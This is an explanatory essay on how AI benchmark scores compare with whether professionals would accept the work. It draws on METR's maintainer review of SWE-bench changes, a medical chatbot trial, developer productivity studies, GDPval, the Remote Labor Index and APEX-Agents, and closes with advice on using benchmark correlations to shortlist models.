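A benchmark can be free of all these faults and still pass work that a professional would reject. Suppose a model reconciles a supplier's account in a firm's spreadsheet, and the grader checks only the closing balance. The balance is right, so the file passes. But the bookkeeper sends it back because the model has typed in totals where the firm uses formulas and renamed a column that the monthly report depends on.

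The instructions mentioned neither formulas nor column names, because everyone at the firm already knows about them. A grader usually checks only what the task asked for. The person responsible for the work also cares whether the result meets unwritten standards, fits with existing work, or causes damage elsewhere, so the acceptance rate is often lower than the pass rate.

Revision can raise the acceptance rate again. Most benchmarks grade a single submission, but the bookkeeper can explain what is wrong and have a new version in minutes. OpenAI points out that the code changes behind coding benchmarks often resulted from long exchanges between a project's maintainers and its contributors. Suppose a reviewer accepts 50 of 100 outputs immediately, and the model fixes 30 of the other 50 after one round of comments. Revision raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 80%, but the reviewer has to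 do 150 reviews instead of 100.

### METR's study of SWE-bench Verified

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the most careful measurement of this gap. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to merge (accept) into a project. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest, which are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified.

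The four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The oldest model was an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years ago. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They weren't far from accepting the rest, since they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to a mergeable version on average. METR treats 68% as the most that any author could expect from these reviewers, and divides by it:

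adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with an acceptance rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The automatic score was 34.9 points higher than the acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. METR's figures imply roughly these averages for the five models:

| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed the automatic grader | 57% |
| Accepted by a maintainer | 22% |
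| Accepted, after the adjustment | 33% |

The maintainers turned down about six in ten of the changes that had passed, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of passing changes weren't mergeable.

The 24-point gap is less precise than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests, because that figure leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 changes. If the true baseline were between 55% and 81%, the adjusted gap would be between about 17 and 30 points. The standard error also doesn't account for how the result might differ with four other maintainers. METR found an adjusted gap of 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, which had only one reviewer.

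METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the grader. In a small check, it found an exception in only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit found many more tasks whose tests reject correct work, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller. But METR also helped the models by asking maintainers to overlook missing software tests, which they would normally require. Some gap very likely exists, because it appeared in all three projects.

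### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose among three main reasons, and each has an equivalent in office work.

| Reason | Problem with the code | Bookkeeping equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | It doesn't fix the reported problem, or has bugs | The reconciliation misses a duplicate payment |
| Breaks other code | It fixes the problem but damages something else | A renamed column breaks the monthly report |
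| Code quality | It is long-winded or ignores the project's standards | Fixed numbers replace formulas |

Many of the rejections were for functional failures rather than style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing changes that didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

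Two models with similar pass rates can therefore differ in a way that matters to a buyer. GPT-5 had 61 passing changes and Sonnet 4.5 had 63. METR also estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. That length was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 when the automatic grader judged the work, but 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 8 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 when the maintainers did. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because few of the benchmark's tasks are that short or that long, but the drop is very large for both models.

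Maintainers outside such a study also reject AI work for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at proposed changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Some didn't build, didn't fix the problem or hadn't been checked enough by the contributor. Others broke a project's rules on AI or went to a maintainer who refuses AI-written code on principle. In most cases the maintainer gave no reason. METR hid who wrote each change, which should have kept most rejections over AI use out of its results, though its maintainers could sometimes have guessed that a model wrote a change.

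### What METR doesn't claim, and newer models

The models had one attempt, in one harness, with no feedback, while a human contributor normally gets to revise, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of mergeable work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. It also says benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% as a sign that a model can resolve 60% of real problems.

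The models are also old. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger. Early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down in a METR trial, but newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that later models speed developers up substantially, which is one reason to expect better results from the late-2026 models.

No study has yet repeated METR's design on 2026 models with the same care. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay that reanalyses METR's data, says that nobody had done so for any model after Sonnet 4.5. The essay concludes that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year, but five models with 30 to 63 passing changes each are too little data to support that conclusion. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than scores, and that evidence nearly disappeared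 when METR looked only at models that had led the field at release.

The nearest thing to a follow-up is FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition published in June 2026 using merge criteria from more than 20 maintainers. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led on the hardest subset with 13.4%, and that maintainers would reject the other 86.6%. These figures cover only the hardest tasks and come from applying written criteria, not from a maintainer's decision on each change, so they don't replicate METR's result.

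Results on FrontierCode suggest that the gap hasn't closed. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.9% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, where software tests decide whether a solution passes, but scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0 at its second-highest effort setting. Some of that difference must come from harder tasks, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of different grading. A buyer shouldn't read a current coding score as an acceptance rate, but shouldn't subtract 24 points from it or halve it to estimate one either.

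### Chatbots and medical decisions

Unlike a maintainer, people who ask a chatbot about their health often can't judge the answer, and they also have to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK.

Each participant received a medical scenario, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain it and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the answers beforehand. One group used their usual sources, and the others talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

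| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show why accuracy fell from 94.9%. When people described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, people failed to pick it out about half the time, because the models typically suggested two or more conditions, most of them wrong. In one extreme case, two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to get emergency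 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores didn't predict any of this. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found that a model could score above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Simulated patients didn't work well as a replacement for real people either. They named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

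The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the percentages describe older models. Current models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but one of the researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. A later trial in China compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* also lists a comparison with the model alone, so the trial could show whether people using a model still do worse than the model by itself.

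Trials with trained users are more encouraging. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but a doctor working with the AI didn't necessarily do better than the AI alone.

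The score a model gets working alone is a better guide for a firm whose software will send the model complete files than for one whose staff or customers will type questions from memory. The second firm needs results from tests in which people like its own users use the model.

### Two studies of programmers at work

Businesses use AI for programming widely enough that researchers can study what companies and developers produce, not just individual tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Output meant merged pull requests, or proposed code changes that the company accepts.

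By April 2026, each active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise. He and colleagues credit AI with raising output to at least about 1.5 times the old level. They can't tell how much of the rest came from AI, because that part of the increase reached everyone at once.

This looks like the acceptance that METR's models failed to get, but the company had changed how it accepted work. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes merged in 2026 had often passed a different check from those merged in 2024, so merge counts from the two years aren't comparable measures of quality.

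Reversals are an incomplete measure of quality. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, reversals per developer had grown 1.4-fold while all changes had grown 1.8-fold. The share of changes that were reversed therefore fell, but the company was undoing more work. Developers don't reverse faults they haven't noticed, and code can be hard to maintain without ever being reversed. The absence of a rise in this share is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it provides little evidence about slow damage.

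In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They estimated how much each measure of output grew after developers adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

| Measure of output | Level compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
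| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted commits would report a 180% gain, and one who counted releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that stands between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. A one-stage version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

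output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to only 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it to 1.26.

The gains shrank further once the software reached the public. More new apps appeared in four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where those obstacles may matter less.

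Both studies measure what happened after people adopted AI tools, but neither compares a model's benchmark score with the results its users got. One of them, by He and colleagues, did check whether developers who used AI gained more than other developers after three model releases, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had impressive benchmark scores. It found no significant extra gain. But the study's logs don't record which model anyone used, and only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so this is very weak evidence against the scores.

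The studies are more useful as a warning about where coding benchmarks sit in the table above. Most of these benchmarks test a single code change, which is close to the stage where AI raises output most. Even if all of a model's changes are acceptable, it may not raise a firm's finished output much when reviewers are already busy.

### Questions to ask about any benchmark

For each of the benchmark's sample tasks, a buyer can ask who would accept the output, what that person would check, and what would happen if they accepted faulty work. The answers can differ greatly between tasks that look equally difficult.

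| Task | Who accepts it | What they would also check | Cost of a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a software bug | The team that maintains the program | Effects on other features; ease of later changes | From a quick repair to an outage |
| Sort incoming receipts | A bookkeeper | Use of the firm's own categories | A few minutes of correction |
| Draft a letter to a client | The partner who signs it | Tone, earlier promises, confidential details | Possibly the client |
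| Advise a caller on symptoms | Often only the caller | Perhaps nothing | Possibly a life |

If the grader covers most of the third column, the score is a reasonable guide to acceptance. Artificial Analysis' edition of AutomationBench, for example, gives a zero for breaking a rule, which catches some side effects that a check on the final result would miss. Benchmarks that professionals grade can cover more of the column. When the grader covers little of it, a pass means only that the work is ready for someone to review.

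The cost of accepting a wrong output determines how much review is worth paying for. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and review costs $3 per output and catches 80 of the errors. If an error costs $5, the firm would spend $3,000 to save $400, so it should skip the review. If an error costs $500, the same review saves $40,000. Review breaks even when an error costs $37.50.

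In the $500 case, the 20 errors that get through still cost $10,000. With a model whose error rate is 3 percentage points lower, six fewer would get through, saving $3,000. But if reviewers have so much AI output to check that they rush and catch only 40 errors instead of 80, the cost of missed errors rises by $20,000, far more than the better model could save.

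## Reading tests built from paid work

The maintainers in METR's study rejected much of the work that an automatic grader had passed. OpenAI's GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and APEX-Agents are benchmarks that try to narrow that gap by taking their tasks from paid work.

The three tests can give very different impressions of the same model. GPT-5.2, a leading model at the start of 2026, matched or beat a professional in 71% of comparisons on GDPval. It passed 23% of the tasks on APEX-Agents and produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects in the RLI. Differences in effort settings are unlikely to explain much of the gap. A manager who saw only one of these results might plan to replace staff or not bother to try the model, depending on the test.

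### What the model gets and who grades it

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The model gets a detailed request and any files it needs. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare its output with an expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

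*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished projects bought from freelancers, mostly on the marketplace Upwork. The final set has 240 projects, which cost an average of $633 each when people did them. The model gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

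*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals acted out client projects for 5 to 10 days, producing emails, spreadsheets and drafts. The model works inside one of 33 of these simulated workplaces, with 166 files on average and no web access. An AI judge then checks the result against about four criteria, and the model passes only if the result meets all of them.

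| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs | A short written answer |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | Just under 2 hours |
| Grader | Professionals in the occupation | Trained evaluators | AI judge |
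| Meaning of a 50% score | The model wins or ties half of the comparisons | A client would accept half of the projects | Half of the attempts meet every criterion |

### A sales quote and an engagement ring

One task from each of the first two tests shows how much the work differs. The quote comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI's review of all three benchmarks. The ring comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

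| | GDPval: sales quote | RLI: engagement ring |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Quote a prospective client for medical equipment | Re-create a client's ring with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) in place of an emerald-cut one (a rectangle) |
| Material | The client's request and an Excel price list | A reference photo and a table of specifications |
| To find or work out | The World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet | The shape of the new stone and its setting |
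| Output | One Excel file | A 3D model, with photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold |
| Standard | An expert's quote | A freelancer's ring, and what a reasonable client would accept |

Nearly everything that matters in the quote is text or numbers. The model can look up the standards, match them to products and check the total by recalculating it. For the ring, it can write code that produces a shape, but it has to look at the shape from several angles to notice mistakes.

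Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those from earlier models, and at first glance it looked finished. But the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, and CAIS judged that a client wouldn't accept the ring.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Task length alone doesn't explain the difference in scores. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, and GPT-5.2 did far worse on it than on GDPval. Within GDPval, win rates fall as tasks get longer, but CAIS found that success on RLI projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person needed increased. Models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician, yet they finish some programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

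The type of file a project requires also helps explain the failures. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of AI outputs were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files. One model delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data work. The early harnesses made the results worse, because they gave agents an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Popular programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux machines some agents used.

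The choice of work also has a large effect on scores. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the RLI because AI could already do much of it, and most legal work because of privacy. That makes the test harder than freelance work as a whole. For APEX-Agents, experts tried their draft tasks on leading models and then made them harder. OpenAI instead chose occupations by total wages, which brings in a lot of research and writing.

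For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked 11 fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. On GDPval, government is one of the sectors where the strongest models came closest to matching professionals. A buyer who hears that AI can do 74% or 12% of "valuable work" should first find out who chose the tasks.

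Instructions matter most for APEX-Agents because its workplaces also contain duplicates and files from unrelated projects, while GDPval and the RLI give the model only the material it needs. OpenAI tested how much GDPval's clear instructions help by cutting its prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

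APEX-Agents also has the strictest pass rule. Gemini 3 Flash, the leader in January 2026, met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task but passed only 24.0% of tasks.

GDPval's preference rule sounds more lenient than the RLI's acceptance rule, but it is probably stricter. A perfectly usable report loses if the expert's is better. OpenAI asked more experts to rate a sample of the outputs with which GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and thought 23% were actually better than the expert's work, which leaves about half as acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost 61% of its comparisons, and the unusable losses come to

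0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 18% of all its outputs

If all the model's winning outputs were usable, about 82% of its work was usable, more than twice its win rate. RLI evaluators can accept work of somewhat lower quality than the freelancer's if it meets the brief equally well, so applying their rule to GDPval would probably widen the gap between the two tests.

### The latest scores

| Test | Best score at publication | Later best score |
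|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (October 2025) | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, Manus (October 2025) | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash (January 2026) | 75.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) |

Fable 5's RLI score was originally 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 were acceptable, which would be 14.6% of all 240 if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now lists 15.8%, which would be 38 of 240.

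The leaderboard gives no margin of error. By the usual formula, the standard error for Fable is about 2.4 points, so its 7.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, is probably real. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5, which scored 6.3%, by only five projects, and that difference could easily be chance.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to better harnesses. CAIS now runs Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI models in Codex, adds tools for using graphical programs and allows up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticises each output as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it. The budget has also grown, from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable because it costs more per token.

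CAIS doesn't report a score for an old model in the new setup, so we can't tell exactly how much of the rise came from the models. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after an earlier upgrade had extended the time limit and added software, which suggests that better conditions alone aren't enough for a high score. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out after these tests, so the best current score may well be higher.

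APEX-Agents scores tripled in eight months, but the earlier and later scores come from different versions of the test. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* links its current leaderboard to version 1.1 of the data. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 (73.5%) are too close to rank, since each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Scores from other sources may also differ from Mercor's. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran the test with its own harness, older tools and default reasoning effort, whereas Mercor used maximum effort, and it warns that the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

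A current GDPval score is harder to find. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). In the launch post, it supports its claim to lead in professional work with other tests, such as AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. GDPval may have become too easy, since Brand and Burnham already considered it in February to be the closest of the three to saturation.

Artificial Analysis runs its own edition of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, now at version 2.1. An AI judge compares the models' outputs on the public tasks with each other, without the experts' versions. The ratings can therefore show that one model beats another, but not whether either matches a professional. The firm also has an edition of APEX-Agents and currently keeps both out of its main index.

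### Expert graders and AI graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, which makes AI judges appealing. GDPval graders spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a task for the first time.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened and inspected the files, then assessed whether a client would accept the work. CAIS adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of the work from four earlier models, about the same share as human evaluators had passed, and then tried it on two new models.

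| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but its pass rates were two to three times too high. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge that can't use the 3D software properly won't notice those flaws.

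OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agree with each other. But a grader with near-human agreement can still be biased in one direction. This one is based on GPT-5, and it agrees with experts less often when it grades OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

AI grading works much better for APEX-Agents, because each criterion is a specific fact that an answer either includes or doesn't. Gemini 3 Flash, which graded the answers, agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 criteria. It wrongly marked 1.9% of the met criteria as failed. At that rate, it would fail about 7% of fully correct answers to tasks with four criteria, if the errors were independent (1 − 0.981⁴). The real share may be lower, since it made no mistakes on the 480 reference answers written by experts.

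Human graders can be unreliable too. Experts agreed only 71% of the time on GDPval, so a single expert's verdict is fairly weak evidence, which is why OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model. The RLI's evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed when the researchers measured this, and two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

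The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every output that evaluators had accepted, then a random 50 projects, and found no wrongful rejections. But a sample of 50 can't rule out wrongful rejections on up to 5.8% of projects, more than twice the best score at the time.

### From a win rate to hours saved

OpenAI also estimated what a GDPval win rate is worth to a professional who tries the model once, reviews the output and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

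expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

The experts needed 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. With 109 minutes of review and a 39% win rate, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 11% less than doing the task without AI. A model needs a win rate of about 28% (113.5 / 404) to save as much time as the review takes. GPT-4o, with 12.5%, would have made the expert slower. If GPT-5.2 Pro took as long as GPT-5 and needed the same review, its 74% win rate would cut the time by nearly half, to about 219 minutes.

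The formula underestimates a model's usefulness because an expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. It also ignores the harm from serious mistakes, which makes the model look more useful than it is. The second group of experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

### Tasks and whole jobs

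Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can do a whole job. The model gets one request and submits one result, without having to ask a client what they want, respond to comments or follow a company's policies. Brand and Burnham compare the tests to SWE-bench Verified, which also covers a narrow part of a profession. They would expect professionals to spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do, if models scored near 100%.

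In a survey behind APEX-Agents, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers spent only 47% of their time on the core activities that the benchmark's tasks come from. Meetings, messages, administration and learning took up much of the rest. A model could therefore pass every task and still leave more than half of the working week largely unchanged.

Epoch AI has since tried a more realistic test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had models gather the context themselves and held them to the standards for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. In an earlier attempt by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. The new score includes credit for partly finished work, so it doesn't mean the models completed 65% of the tasks.

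### The best public evidence, for the work it covers

None of the tests' owners is neutral. OpenAI sells models, so like any vendor with its own test, it has an incentive to favor its own products, although it published a GDPval ranking with Anthropic's model on top. Meta owns part of Scale AI. Mercor wants to sell evaluation to businesses, and Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that investors put in $750 million for that purpose in November.

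These tests are still the best public evidence on professional work. Two of them compare the model with a person who did the task, which most benchmarks don't. Without a human result, a score is easy to misread. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 junior accountants simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. The study covers only four tasks and comes from Mercor, but it shows that a model scoring 40% could already outperform the people a firm would otherwise assign.

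Buyers can also read many of the tasks. A law firm can go through all 160 legal tasks in APEX-Agents and see how many resemble its own work. Rankings can also differ by profession. In January, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were a point apart overall, but Gemini was 7 points ahead in law and GPT-5.2 was 3.4 points ahead in consulting. Even with 160 tasks per profession, both gaps could be due to chance. GDPval's results for a single occupation are much weaker evidence, because its published win rates come from the 220 public tasks, only five per occupation.

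Many buyers won't find their work in any of these tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to 923 occupations. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing occupations, but only 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations and 12 of 89 healthcare occupations. In 715 of the 923 occupations, every task has fewer than five prompts across the benchmarks.

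## Using published scores to make a shortlist

Even a buyer whose occupation barely appears in any benchmark can learn something from published scores, because a model that does well on one kind of test usually does well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measures this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

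If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI warns that including old models inflates the correlations between benchmarks. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the right order. A buyer usually chooses among models released a few months apart, and their scores correlate less across benchmarks.

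Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found the same problem in twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Four of them resemble paid work or multi-step tool use. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of those four from their average on the other eleven, and the averages explained 77% of the variance. Release date and scale alone explained 46%, which weakens the case for a single index. The predictions were typically off by about half a standard deviation, enough to reverse the ranking of two neighbouring models. Zhu advises buyers to compare models that came out at about the same time.

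Epoch AI's capabilities index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, is reasonable for spotting weak models but can hide differences between strong ones. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI accounted for general capability and found a smaller pattern in which some models were better at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme examples were all Claude models. The pattern was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, two models with the same index score could differ a lot at reading scanned invoices.

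### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues that benchmarks are much better for ranking models than for measuring their performance. His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, draws on ImageNet, the image-recognition test that dominated the field in the 2010s. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, deliberately matching ImageNet only in size, and trained the main models of that era on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

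If this held for language models, a buyer could ignore the 83% in a launch table and still trust which model came first. Hardt doesn't think it does. Image models were all trained on the same data, but language models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile, and adding weak models can change the order of the top ones.

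This can happen when a leaderboard averages ranks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. The leaderboard then adds two weaker models that score below both on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that test, its average rank becomes 2.0, and B takes the lead, although neither model's scores have changed.

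Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect of unequal preparation on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time, and two mathematics tests did so only slightly more often. The researchers call this agreement modest, while Epoch AI calls nearly the same figure high. When every model first got the same training for each test, agreement rose to about 88%. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the figures may differ for the models most firms buy.

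Rankings of current models also depend on how scores are combined. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compares its own ranking with Artificial Analysis' index. Claude Fable 5.1 is first on both, but Kimi K3 is 9th on one and 17th on the other, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is 10th and 22nd. These large differences in rank reflect small differences in score, since only 2.5 points separate 9th place from 22nd on the index.

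Few studies compare a benchmark ranking with results on real cases. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested how well models predict the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff. Siddiqui and Perera then disguised 33 real changes at software teams, government contact centres and other workplaces, and ranked 12 models on how well they predicted the results. The top five models were the same in both rankings, as were the bottom three, but the model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on the real cases.

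The benchmark put 89% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for price and 60% for the LMArena chat leaderboard. This is encouraging, but the benchmark and the real cases involved the same kind of forecasting, a much closer match than most buyers will find. The real cases also separated the models only weakly, so the middle of that ranking could easily have been different.

### Why scores are better for ruling out than for choosing

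An agreement rate of 77% is an average over easy and hard comparisons. Suppose that models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the benchmark correlates with the firm's own work at 0.75, about as strongly as two typical benchmarks correlate with each other. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring model is also better at the firm's work is

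chance = Φ(r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

Here r is the correlation, d is the lead in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The last column repeats the calculation for a benchmark that is less like the firm's work.

| Lead on the benchmark | Chance of being better at the work, r = 0.75 | Same, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 55% |
| 10 points | 79% | 66% |
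| 20 points | 95% | 79% |
| 30 points | 99% | 89% |

Buyers should use published scores to rule out candidates, not to choose among those that remain. Picking a model because it leads by 3 points is only a little better than tossing a coin, but a buyer will rarely regret dropping a model that is 20 or 30 points behind, provided the benchmark resembles the work.
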